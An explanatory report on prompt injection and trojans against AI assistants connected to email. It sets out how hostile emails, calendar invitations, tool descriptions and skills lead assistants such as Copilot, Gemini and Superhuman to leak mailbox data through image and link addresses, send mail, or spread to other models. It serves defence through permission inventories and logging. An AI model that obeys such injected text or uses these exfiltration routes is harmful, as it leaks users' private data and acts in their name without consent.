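# Prompt injection and trojans in AI assistants connected to email: unauthorised actions, spread to other models, and attribution

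## How a language model is connected to a mailbox

An AI assistant is an application in which a language model reads a user's data and acts on connected services for that user. Large suppliers now offer email connections as a standard feature. ChatGPT can search an Outlook mailbox, look up colleagues and contacts and, where administrators permit it, send mail from a shared mailbox, according to OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT*. Google runs a comparable service for Gmail that outside applications such as Anthropic's Claude can use.

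Anyone who knows an email address can send text to its mailbox. An assistant that reads the mail also reads this text, and it acts with the permissions of the mailbox's owner. This allows prompt injection, in which hostile text makes a model do something its user never asked for. Trojans are a related danger. They are components that do their advertised job but also do something harmful. Either can cause an assistant to read and send mail in the user's name. The compromise may then spread to other models, and investigators may struggle to identify who caused it.

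For example, an employee might have an assistant that can search mail, read contacts, fetch web pages, send mail and pass tasks to a second language model that the company runs. The employee asks it to summarise today's mail and answer the supplier. The supplier has asked whether a delivery can move to Thursday.

### From the request to the reply

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text usually no longer than a word, and produces more tokens. It cannot open a mailbox itself. Ordinary software around the model controls what goes into the sequence and what happens to the text that comes out.

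That software first assembles the prompt. It starts with the system instructions, which the company or the assistant's maker wrote, then adds a list of available tools, then the employee's request. The list gives each tool's name, a description of when and how to use it, and the arguments it takes. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that these definitions go into the system message, in a syntax the model was trained on, and take up room there like any other text.

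In many assistants the list comes from an MCP server, a program that offers tools to a model through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. The application requests the specifications of the available tools from the server. Google's *MCP Reference* shows this step for Gmail, and its *Configure the Gmail MCP server* lists the 30 tools that Google's server offers. The ones that matter for the supplier's message are search_threads, get_thread and reply.

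The model now produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here it names search_threads and gives today's date. The call is only text, so the application runs the matching code and contacts Gmail, presenting an OAuth token, a credential that lets it use the employee's account without the password. Gmail returns today's threads. The application adds them to the sequence and sends everything back to the model, including the instructions, the tool definitions, the request and the earlier call. The model may then call get_thread to open the supplier's message, and the cycle repeats until the model writes an answer for the employee instead of another call. OpenAI's guide sets no fixed number of rounds.

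To answer the supplier, the model calls reply with the text it has written. Some services then wait for the user's approval. Google's server asks for it before an agent sends mail, and TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes the same step in ChatGPT, where the reviewer opened the planned message, checked it and clicked Allow. Without this step, the software sends the mail as soon as it runs the call.

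Just before the model writes the reply, the sequence looks roughly like this:

| Part of the sequence | Who wrote it | Role label |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The company or the assistant's maker | system or developer |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever publishes each tool | system or developer |
| The request to summarise and answer | The employee | user |
| Calls to search and open mail | The model | assistant |
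| Text of today's messages | Anyone who wrote to the employee today | tool |

### What the role labels do

The labels in the right-hand column correspond to levels of authority. In OpenAI's harmony format, which it used to train its open-weight gpt-oss models, the order from highest to lowest is system, developer, user, assistant, tool. If a message in the inbox contradicts the employee, the model should follow the employee. It may use facts from the supplier's email in its reply, but instructions in that email carry no authority.

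*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces roles to a problem with early models, which might continue a question with another question. People therefore typed labels for the user and the assistant in front of each line to show that an answer should follow. Developers later replaced these labels with formal tags that software inserts, and added more roles as their products needed them. Along the way, the tags also came to be used to mark trust, although roles were not originally a security measure.

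*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that modern chat formats mark the boundaries between messages with special tokens that only the software can insert. If a stranger types the same characters into an email, they become ordinary text tokens. A model could therefore always tell where a passage came from by finding the last special token before it and reading the role that follows that token. A two-layer network is enough to do this.

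A model may not learn that rule in training, because other clues give the same answer in ordinary conversations. Short requests tend to come from users, and blocks of structured data tend to come from tools. A model that relies on these clues does equally well in training but fails when somebody writes an email that sounds like the employee.

Ye and colleagues looked for this failure inside four open-weight models. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the models' internal activity while the models processed identical web text under different role tags, so that the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then put user messages from 200 real conversations under the tool tag. The probe still gave the messages an average probability of 76 to 88% of being user text, and never more than 20% of being tool text. The researchers also tried 1,000 times to get an agent to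 upload a private file, keeping the command the same and varying the text around it. They succeeded in 2% of the attempts that the probe rated least like user text and 70% of those it rated most like user text.

Commercial models show the same weakness in their behaviour. Edelman and colleagues used the office tasks in AgentDojo, a public test environment for agents, to compare how often a model carried out a malicious task at the real user's request with how often it did so when the request was in a tool result and imitated a user's message. For most of the models tested, the tool label made very little difference to what the model did. The rates were 49.8% and 47.8% for GPT-5.4, and 28.6% and 29.7% for Claude Opus 5. The gap was larger for Claude Opus 4.8, at 34.8% and 22.0%. The set-up favoured the attacker, since the researchers could place any text in the tool result and nothing filtered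 it. A mail tool that removes or rewrites suspicious characters might do better. The tests also did not cover OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra.

Additional training helps mainly against the kind of imitation it covers. When the same researchers trained one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to ignore misleading style, it handled new examples of misleading style well but improved only slightly against misleading structure.

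Models don't reliably follow the order of authority even when nobody is attacking. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models harmless instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as five ways of capitalising a field name, and varied only the position, role and label of each. In every Qwen model, a policy placed first, in the system message, lost most of its conflicts with later lines. The gpt-oss models followed the policy in most of the conflicts in which they acted. For tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the system message less often than the same text sent first as a labelled user message. By a keyword count, at most 2.92% of the replies that settled a two-way conflict mentioned the conflict or hedged. None of these is a leading commercial model, so the results may not apply to those.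 But an employee with an assistant like these would rarely learn from the summary that one of the day's messages had contradicted the company's instructions.

Some researchers have tried to build the separation between instructions and data into the model. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found no dedicated mechanism for this in any of them. Neither prompt wording nor fine-tuning produced a model that separated the two reliably and stayed useful. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the architecture by rotating the numerical representation of each data token, so that the same word enters the network in a different form depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. The network still has to learn how to use this difference. Edelman and colleagues note that the developers of several related designs report better resistance to injection but did not test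 them against imitated special tokens.

### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem, called SQL injection. A website that looks up a customer may build its database query by joining a fixed command, written in the language SQL, to whatever the visitor typed into a form. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change the command to read or delete data they should not be able to access. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the website sends the command with an empty slot and passes the visitor's text separately. The database engine then treats that text only as a value, even if it contains SQL.

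An assistant's prompt joins trusted text to untrusted text, as a query open to SQL injection does, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against the comparison in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that the two problems can't be fixed in the same way. A database handles commands and values differently, so a defence can enforce that separation. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Detecting attacks, training models to prefer real instructions and marking which passages are data all try to add that distinction. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection.

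The special tokens record where each passage came from, and the software that runs the model stores the true role of every message, so it goes slightly too far to claim that there is no distinction at all. A parameterised query protects a database whatever the visitor types, because the database engine has to act on the distinction. The assistant has no such component, so a role label protects the mailbox only as far as the model has been trained to follow it. It is an open question whether better training or a different architecture could close this gap. Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may overcome the particular imitation they studied, but they consider adding more examples to the training data a brittle fix.

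David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program with high privileges that somebody with lower privileges induces to use them. The employee's assistant fits this description because it can send mail from the employee's account and a stranger cannot. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", and the design has to allow for that. A company planning such a connection should assume that anyone who can get text in front of the model may be able to use its tools, and ask whether it could accept the result.

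### Direct injection, indirect injection and trojans

The usual terms for these attacks are easiest to keep apart by asking where the hostile element sits.

In direct prompt injection, the hostile text is in the user's input. Typically, a person with access to the assistant types text meant to override the company's instructions. The user may also be the victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) mentions a web page that adds hostile text to whatever a visitor copies from it, so the visitor unknowingly pastes the attack into a chatbot. This is still direct injection by location, because the text arrives as user input and carries the user's authority.

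In indirect prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in content that the assistant reads, and the model follows them as if they were legitimate. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it. For the employee's assistant, this content includes the day's mail, any web page it fetches and whatever the second company model returns. Google advises users of its Gmail server to avoid having an assistant process emails from unverified sources. This advice is hard to follow because an inbox is partly for receiving mail from strangers.

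A trojan is a component that works as advertised but also contains hidden harmful behaviour. The component may be a tool, an API service, a model or an agent skill, which is an installable package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an assistant loads to perform a kind of task. For example, the employee's contact-lookup tool might return the right addresses but also send a copy of each one to the tool's publisher. The model has called the tool properly and has not been misled. The harm comes from the tool's code, so deleting suspicious mail would not prevent it.

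A tool whose description contains hostile instructions is harder to classify. For example, the contact-lookup tool might work correctly, but its description might also contain an instruction to forward certain messages to an outside address. Like an injection, this attack works through text that the model follows. But the text arrived when the application fetched the tool specifications from the MCP server, not in the employee's request or the day's mail.

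Classified by location, a malicious tool description is a trojan that does its harm through injected text. A hostile email affects the assistant only once the assistant retrieves it, whereas a tool description enters the prompt whenever the application loads the tool, even if no mail has arrived. An investigator who searches only the inbox will not find it. The description also has more authority than an email, because OpenAI places tool definitions in the system message or, in the harmony format, in the developer message, which takes priority over user messages.

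The answer changes if the same tool has a clean description but returns a contact entry in which a stranger has written instructions. The attack is then an indirect injection, because the hostile content is in the data the tool returns, not in the tool itself.

### Origin of the terms

Prompt injection got its name in September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, asked to translate a text, followed an instruction inside the text instead. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, and hoped for an interface that would accept instructions and data separately. Four days after that post, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable way to beat prompt injection. In an April 2023 update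 to the first post, he called separating instructions from data extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of language models.

In those first examples, the hostile text went straight into the prompt. Greshake and colleagues introduced the term indirect prompt injection in 2023 and built a synthetic assistant to demonstrate it. The assistant ran on OpenAI models of the time, including GPT-4. It could search the web, open pages, read and send email, read an address book and keep notes in a memory, which is close to what the employee's assistant can do today. In one demonstration, the model received an email containing injected text, read the address book and sent the text on to the contacts, where other models would process it when reading their own users' mail. In another, the model saved part of an injection to its memory. After a reset, it followed the same instructions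 again as soon as the user asked it to read its notes.

These demonstrations used prepared content, with no real mailboxes or recipients. The researchers did not measure success rates, so they showed that the attack was possible but not how often it would succeed or how far it would spread. Later experiments on self-spreading messages took up those questions. The models of 2023 had also had little training in recognising which instructions to ignore. Greshake and colleagues did report that their injected texts often worked on the first attempt, and they left the spelling mistakes in to show how little skill was needed.

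## Listing what the assistant can do in the user's name

The damage from a successful injection depends on what the assistant has permission to do. Employees often grant those permissions in a few seconds, on the screen that connects the mailbox. Anyone assessing such a connection should list the permissions granted there, and then what each of the assistant's tools can do with them.

### What the employee grants

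To connect the mailbox, the assistant's software sends the employee to the mail provider's own sign-in page. The employee logs in, and the page lists the permissions requested for the assistant. If the employee agrees, the provider issues an OAuth token to the software. The token's scope is the set of actions it permits, such as reading or sending mail. The software attaches the token to every later request, and the provider checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the action.

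Microsoft calls this delegated access. The application acts on behalf of the signed-in user and can reach only what that user can. But the provider also treats any request that carries the employee's token as the employee's own. The token identifies the account and the application, but not the text that led the model to make the call. If a stranger's email induces the assistant to write to the supplier, Gmail receives the same kind of call as when the employee asks for it.

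This access continues after the employee closes the assistant. Access tokens for Microsoft accounts expire after about an hour, according to Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP*, the documentation of a commercial Outlook connector. The connector therefore also requests the offline_access permission, which gives it a refresh token that it can exchange for new access tokens without another login.

The main mail scopes at Google and Microsoft divide the possible actions differently:

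| What the token permits | Gmail scope | Microsoft Graph permission |
|---|---|---|
| Reading senders, subjects and similar details, without the message text | gmail.metadata | Mail.ReadBasic |
| Reading messages | gmail.readonly | Mail.Read |
| Writing drafts without being able to send them | None | Mail.ReadWrite, which also allows changing and deleting mail |
| Sending mail | gmail.send | Mail.Send |
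| Writing drafts and sending | gmail.compose | Mail.ReadWrite and Mail.Send together |
| Changing mailbox settings | gmail.settings.basic | MailboxSettings.ReadWrite |

Google requires a separate permission for contacts, according to Nylas' *Gmail API OAuth scopes reference*. The settings permissions, which are easy to overlook, let an application create mail filters or rules, and an Outlook rule can forward incoming messages to another address. A rule stays in the mailbox after the employee withdraws the token. An assistant that summarises and answers mail does not need these permissions.

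Google classifies its scopes by how much user data they expose, not by the harm an assistant could do with them. It labels gmail.readonly "restricted", its strictest category, and gmail.send only "sensitive". A company worried about false messages to its suppliers would have reason to treat gmail.send as the riskier of the two.

By default, Microsoft's permission list does not require an administrator's consent for delegated Mail.Read or Mail.Send, although an organisation's own policy may. Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions* explains that Microsoft tightened its standard policy in 2025 to give administrators more control over outside applications' access to mail and chat. A later Topedia post, *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions*, adds that users who have already consented to an application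 can keep using it. A company that relies on the new policy should therefore still look for old grants.

### Three events that people call impersonation

After a breach, a claim that the attacker impersonated the employee can refer to three different events. Two ordinary checks, sender authentication and multi-factor login, may stop none of them. In sender authentication, the receiving mail server uses the SPF, DKIM and DMARC standards to check whether a message comes from a system authorised to send for the domain in its From address. Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, when somebody signs in.

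**A misled assistant sends mail from the employee's real account.** The message passes sender authentication because the company's own mail system sent it. Multi-factor login does not stop it, because the employee completed that step when connecting the mailbox, and sending a message with the resulting token does not start a new login. A supplier who receives the message sees the right address, perhaps in an existing conversation.

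**The model mistakes outside text for the employee's instruction.** Ye et al. and Edelman et al. both measured this impersonation, which happens inside the prompt. The attacker can write from a properly configured domain under a truthful address, so the message passes sender authentication, which verifies where a message came from but doesn't affect whether a model obeys it. Nobody logs in to the employee's account, so two-factor authentication isn't triggered. The result may be a false email to the supplier, a web request or a misleading summary.

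A thief with a stolen token can use the account without going through the model, so training the model to resist injection would not prevent this. Attackers used tokens stolen from Salesloft's Drift chat service this way in 2025. The token shows that a login has already taken place, so the provider does not ask for a second factor unless the company has tied the token to a particular device or network. Mail the thief sends through the account passes sender authentication for the same reason the assistant's mail does. A stolen refresh token is more useful than an access token because it lasts longer, though the thief may also need the application's own secret to use it.

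A company needs two lists, one of the tools the application offers the model and one of the actions the token's scope allows. Injected text can only make the model use those tools, while a thief with the token can do anything within its scope. Suppose the application offers only tools for searching and opening mail, but its token has the Gmail scope gmail.modify, which also covers sending. A hostile email cannot make this assistant send anything, but a thief or a trojaned mail tool with the token can send mail.

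### The confused deputy and excessive agency

David C's comparison with a confused deputy goes back to Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, about a compiler at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the records to be overwritten because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

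Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, with no way to keep them apart. Hardy proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorise its use. The compiler would then write debugging output only to a file for which the user had supplied a capability, and this user would have had none for the billing file. An OAuth token for sending mail, by contrast, authorises sending in general, and the model fills in the recipient from whatever text it has read.

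OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, calls this problem excessive agency. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as a vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever the cause, so it includes the model's own mistakes as well as attacks. OWASP traces it to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, and illustrates all three with an assistant that is only supposed to summarise a mailbox. The developer has chosen a mail tool that can also send, and a hostile email makes the assistant search for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could have prevented this by choosing a tool that only reads, requesting a token that only permits reading, or requiring the user to press "send" on every message.

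Removing the send tool stops a misled model from sending email, but anyone who steals the access token can still use it to send. Removing the send permission from the token stops both, because the email provider refuses the request. This follows the security principle of least privilege, which is to grant only the access a task needs.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The new edition compares practitioners' opinions with data on thousands of incidents. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that the opinions and the data agree most clearly on this risk. The ranking therefore draws on more than expert opinion, but it doesn't show how often assistants with too many permissions cause harm.

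### How data can leave without an email

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together expose an assistant's user to data theft: the assistant has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions, and the assistant uses the outside connection to send the data to the attacker. A mailbox meets the first two conditions because it holds both confidential messages and messages from strangers, so the attacker only needs a way to get the data out.

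An assistant without permission to send email can still leak data through web addresses. If it requests a page whose address ends in a customer's name, the site's owner can find the name in the server's log. An image from an outside site can leak data in the same way, because the program that displays the image must first request its address. A link sends the data once somebody clicks on it.

Researchers at Aim Labs demonstrated this on Microsoft 365 Copilot with an attack called EchoLeak. Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025) explains that the attacker sent an email written so that Copilot would retrieve it when the user later asked an ordinary question. Instructions in the email made Copilot put private data into the address of an image. Microsoft had restricted outside images, but its filter missed one way of writing image links, and a trusted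 Microsoft address forwarded requests to other sites. The data could therefore get out without Copilot sending an email. Microsoft has since fixed the fault.

An assistant allowed to write only to its own user can also leak data. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (PromptArmor, May 2026) describes an attack on a product that asked for approval before sending most messages, but not before messaging its own user. Hostile instructions in an agent skill made the product send the user a Teams message with external images. The image addresses contained download links for the user's files, which anyone could open without logging in. When the user viewed the message, the images loaded and the attacker received the links. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring for such products, ran five trials of one injection, and all five succeeded. That is too few to estimate a success rate but enough to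 show that the route existed.

An assistant with restricted web access can still leak data. Anthropic limited Claude's web-fetching tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that the model could not build an address out of private data. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, described how Ayush Paul used this exception to make Claude spell out the user's name, home city and employer through its choice of links. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) gives a less obvious example of how data can leak, through a tool that replies to comments on a software issue, where the whole conversation may be public.

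Willison advises users who combine their own tools to avoid the trifecta entirely. Recent results suggest this may be stricter than necessary for some products now. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that an outside company made 720 injection attempts against three Anthropic models in Claude Code's auto mode, in which software decides whether to allow an action, and that none succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation. The tests covered a coding tool, so they do not establish that an email assistant would do as well.

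The trifecta also tests only for data theft. A false message asking the supplier to pay into a different account could do serious harm without revealing anything private. Meta's later "Rule of Two" covers changes to data and systems as well as outside communication, and an inventory should do the same.

### The inventory for the employee's assistant

The table below is for an assistant that has a token to read and send one employee's mail, can fetch any public page, and acts without anyone's approval.

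| Tool | What it reads | Who can write to that source | What it can change or send | Can the act be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and open mail | The whole mailbox, including old messages | Anyone who knows the address | Nothing by itself | There is no change to undo, but other tools can now pass on the text |
| Read contacts | Names, addresses and other details | The employee and the company; outsiders too if the service saves senders automatically | Nothing by itself | There is no change to undo, but other tools can now pass on the details |
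| Fetch web pages | Any public page | Whoever controls the page | Sends the requested address, and any data in it, to the site | No |
| Send mail | Nothing; the model supplies the text | Anyone whose text the model has read may influence the message | Sends a message from the employee's address to anyone | Not reliably, once the message has left the company |
| Pass a task to the second model | The second model's reply | Anyone whose text the second model has read | Sends the task and any data in it; may set off the second model's own tools | Depends on those tools |

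A tool that looks harmless in its own row may be dangerous when combined with another. Searching mail changes nothing and fetching a web page seems routine, but together they complete the trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can send an email instructing the model to find a contract and request a web address on the attacker's server that contains the contract's price. This would still work if the company deleted the whole "Send mail" row.

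The entry for the second model is incomplete until the company draws up the same table for that model. If the second model can update the customer database, an outsider who can influence the employee's assistant may also be able to influence the database.

### If the assistant writes drafts instead of sending

Using drafts changes the "Send mail" row. The tool now saves a message in the employee's mailbox, where the employee can delete it. The supplier receives nothing until the employee presses "send".

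How firmly a draft-only limit holds depends on the mail provider. With Microsoft, the company can grant the assistant Mail.ReadWrite without Mail.Send, and the service will then block any direct attempt to send. However, Mail.ReadWrite also lets the assistant alter and delete existing mail, which adds an entry to the table. With Google, any scope that allows drafts also allows sending. A draft-only Gmail assistant therefore depends on the application not offering a send tool, and someone with a stolen token could still send mail.

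Limiting the assistant to drafts also relies on the employee reading them properly. Willison reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among the requests they were asked to approve, and only 13.6% refused it. The figure may not apply to drafts, since an employee checking a single letter to a supplier may well be more careful than a developer approving a stream of commands, but it is a reason not to assume that review will always work. Using drafts does not change the web-fetching row. A draft with an external image could also leak data when the employee opens it, if the mail program loads such images.

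### If one service account replaces the employees' tokens

Some companies connect an assistant for everybody through one shared service account. In Microsoft's system this can mean using application permissions, which work without a signed-in user. Mail.Read and Mail.Send keep their names, but as application permissions they cover the whole organisation. Mail.Read covers all mailboxes, and Mail.Send lets the application send mail as any user. An administrator must approve these permissions and can restrict the application to particular mailboxes.

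Without that restriction, the table's first row covers the whole company's mail, and anyone who writes to any employee can put text there. The "Send mail" row covers messages from every employee's address. A stranger who writes to the sales desk might cause the assistant to search the finance director's mail. The application may try to confine each session to one person, but the mail provider no longer enforces this. OWASP's examples of excessive permissions include a tool that is meant for one user but connects through an account that can open everybody's files. A thief who obtains the credential gains access to every employee's mailbox.

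Microsoft also offers Entra Agent ID, which gives an agent its own identity that administrators can monitor. According to Microsoft, such an agent can still use delegated Mail.Read, which is limited to one user's data, but cannot receive some powerful permissions even with an administrator's consent. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) tested 1,041 permissions and found that the system blocked 97 and allowed 944, including six that the tester classed as dangerous. Microsoft also allows agents to hold roles such as Exchange Administrator, which manages an organisation's mail system. A company that gives its assistant a separate identity therefore still has to check every permission and role attached to it.

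## Following an injected instruction from the inbox to an action

In the earlier example, a stranger sent an email instructing the assistant to find a contract and send its price to an outside website. The attack works only if five steps happen in order. The email must reach the mailbox, the assistant must retrieve it into the model's context (the text the model is working from), and the model must treat the request as an instruction to follow. The model must then produce a tool call or a specially written answer, and other software must act on that output.

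The best-documented example of the whole path from inbox to action is EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that could leak data through an image address. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April but found related problems in May. Microsoft finished the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install, and the flaw became public on 11 June. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that the delay was unusually long, partly because the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn about a new kind of flaw. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a later case study, credits Aim Labs with the discovery.

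The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists two severity scores out of 10 for EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft judged that an attack could reach beyond the vulnerable component and allow some tampering with data, while the US database judged that it could do neither. In the same record, an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA dated 14 June 2025 lists no exploitation. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers, according to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*.

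### Delivery

The message must get past the spam filter and land somewhere the assistant reads. EchoLeak worked from any sender's address, according to Aim's own technical account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). Spam filters stop some attempts. *Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Heinzelmann and Port, describes a 2025 test by the security company ERNW of Shortwave, an email client that adds an AI assistant to a Gmail account. Shortwave treated any message Gmail had marked as spam as spam too, so the attack needed a sender that Gmail accepted.

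If an assistant reads the user's calendar, injected instructions can also reach it through invitations. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded by email. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) point out in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that an attacker may count as a known sender after earlier contact with the victim. Google warns that the known-senders setting may reveal to people that they are not in the user's contacts, which could discourage users from choosing it.

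Delivery leaves good evidence, because the message stays in the mailbox and the mail server records its arrival. Investigators should save the original source of the message, since a screenshot or printout omits any text the sender made invisible.

### Retrieval into the model's context

Next, the assistant must retrieve the message. When the employee asks for a summary of today's mail, the search returns everything that arrived today, so a stranger's email only has to arrive that day. Copilot instead searches the user's mail, files and chats for material relevant to each question. Aim's researchers could not know what the victim would ask, so they wrote a long email that covered several common office subjects. In their tests, Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics.

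EchoLeak's "zero-click" label is therefore easy to misread. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot about a subject mentioned in it. Goldman's article describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background, but in Ravia's account the email enters the context only when Copilot retrieves it to answer a question.

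Some features make it more likely that the assistant will retrieve an attacker's email. Shortwave has ready-made buttons for organising the inbox and finding urgent mail. These pass many messages to the model at once, so ERNW's hostile email only had to be among them.

The hostile text must also still be present after the software prepares the email for the model. A sender can hide text from a human reader with methods such as invisible styling or comments in the email's HTML code. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, cautions that whether such text reaches the model depends on the tool. One assistant might pass on the whole source of the message, and another only what the employee would see. Removing hidden text is useful, but it does not help against an instruction that looks like an ordinary sentence.

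Aim's pages differ on whether customers could have blocked EchoLeak at this step. Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented it. On a shorter question-and-answer page, Aim writes that organisations could configure Copilot not to use external emails. That setting would keep strangers' emails out of the context, but the assistant could then not answer the supplier.

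A good log of this step contains the search call, the identifiers of the messages it returned and the exact text sent to the model. The mail provider may be able to show that the application opened a message, but only the assistant's software can show whether the message's hidden text reached the model.

### Acceptance as an instruction

For the attack to work, the model must follow the injected text, not just read it. The experiments on role labels showed how easily this can happen when outside text resembles a user's request. Many products therefore add a classifier, a separate program that checks emails for injections before they reach the main model. Microsoft had one in front of Copilot, but it missed Aim's message, which was worded like a normal request to the recipient. Ravia thinks such messages are inherently hard to detect and adds that there are few good collections of real injections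 for training classifiers. A very strict classifier could also block legitimate emails, such as a supplier's request for documents.

ERNW's testers first tried techniques that had worked on other models. These failed, but a simple request in plain English succeeded. Heinzelmann and Port also warn that the same text can produce different results each time, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that an assistant is safe.

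Aim proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for what happened inside Copilot, where text from outside the organisation directed the model to the organisation's private data without the user's consent. Ravia argues that naming narrower kinds of injection helps people build defences against each. Willison sees it as the same weakness that underlies all prompt injection and thinks it needs no new name.

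No log entry shows when the model began following an injected instruction, so investigators have to compare the employee's request with what the model did next. Copilot normally refers to the sources of its answers, which might have led a user to the hostile email, but Aim's message made Copilot leave that reference out.

### The tool call or crafted answer

The model can carry out an injected instruction only if the software offers it a suitable tool at that moment, the token's scope covers the action, and the user approves the action if the product asks. Browser assistants may have especially powerful tools. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes a 2026 demonstration against an Anthropic product that could run code in web pages. Using instructions hidden in an email, the demonstration progressed from a harmless test message to the takeover of accounts on several platforms.

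Copilot could not send email by itself, so Aim's attack used the text of its answer. The first version relied on a link that the user would have to click. Replacing the link with an image removed the need for a click, but the request still had to go through a site that Microsoft had approved. The first suitable service the researchers found worked only if the user accepted an invitation. They completed the attack with a second service that did not require this.

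Four kinds of control failed: the classifier on incoming text, the filter on outgoing links, the list of approved sites, and the source references that should have shown the user where an answer came from. Each covered only some forms of the problem. A list of approved sites failed in a similar way in a January 2026 demonstration against the email product Superhuman. Willison explains in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* that the list included a Google address that also hosts forms, so a request to load an "image" from it could submit data to an attacker's form. Once a hostile email had arrived, a request to summarise recent mail caused the assistant to send out the contents of dozens of other messages. Superhuman has fixed the fault.

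A tool call should appear in the application's log with all its arguments, such as the recipient and text of an email. A crafted answer may remain in the chat history, but investigators need its raw form because an image address that carried data out may appear on screen only as a broken image.

### The effect

The final step happens outside the model, when a mail provider sends the message, a browser loads the image, or a person acts on a false summary.

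A sent email usually leaves a copy in the Sent folder and an entry in the provider's log. Data sent out inside a web address may be harder to find. In EchoLeak, a company log that recorded only website names would show an ordinary connection to Microsoft. The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the conversation so far and any mail or files it had retrieved to answer the question.

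A false summary may leave even less evidence. If the assistant tells the employee that the supplier has new bank details, the employee may make the payment personally. The assistant has then used only its mail-reading tool, and a human has approved the payment. The only evidence of the attack would be the email and the summary, if the company has kept both.

### Calendar invitations against Gemini

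Nassi and colleagues studied assistants that can also control other applications and household devices. They used their own accounts to test three Google assistants: Gemini on the web, Gemini on phones and Google Assistant. They usually put the hostile text in the title of a calendar invitation or the subject of an email, and it took effect after the user asked about upcoming events or recent mail.

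Google's assistant used a main model, the orchestrator, to assign work to separate agents for the calendar, mail, home devices and so on. As precautions, only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent's context was private. But the orchestrator received each agent's output, and the calendar agent's output included event titles, so the hostile instruction reached the one component that could start the other agents. In several tests, the instruction took effect only after the user's next message, such as "thank you". A log of such an attack would show a window in the home opening after that message, so an investigator would have to look further back to find the calendar invitation that contained the instruction.

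The researchers describe 14 scenarios in five classes and rate the risk of each. They then estimate the risk that would remain if the supplier adopted their proposed defences.

| Class | Scenario | Risk at the time | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning, which affects one conversation | Abusive speech | High | Low |
| | Unwanted promotion | Medium | Very low |
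| | Phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Long-term memory poisoning, which affects later conversations | Disinformation | Low | Very low |
| Tool misuse, in which the agent that read the text also acts on it | Deleting or adding calendar events | Medium | Very low |
| Automatic agent invocation, in which a different agent acts | Opening windows | Critical | Medium |
| | Switching on a boiler or lights (two scenarios) | High | Low |
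| Automatic app invocation, in which the assistant opens another program on the phone | Downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
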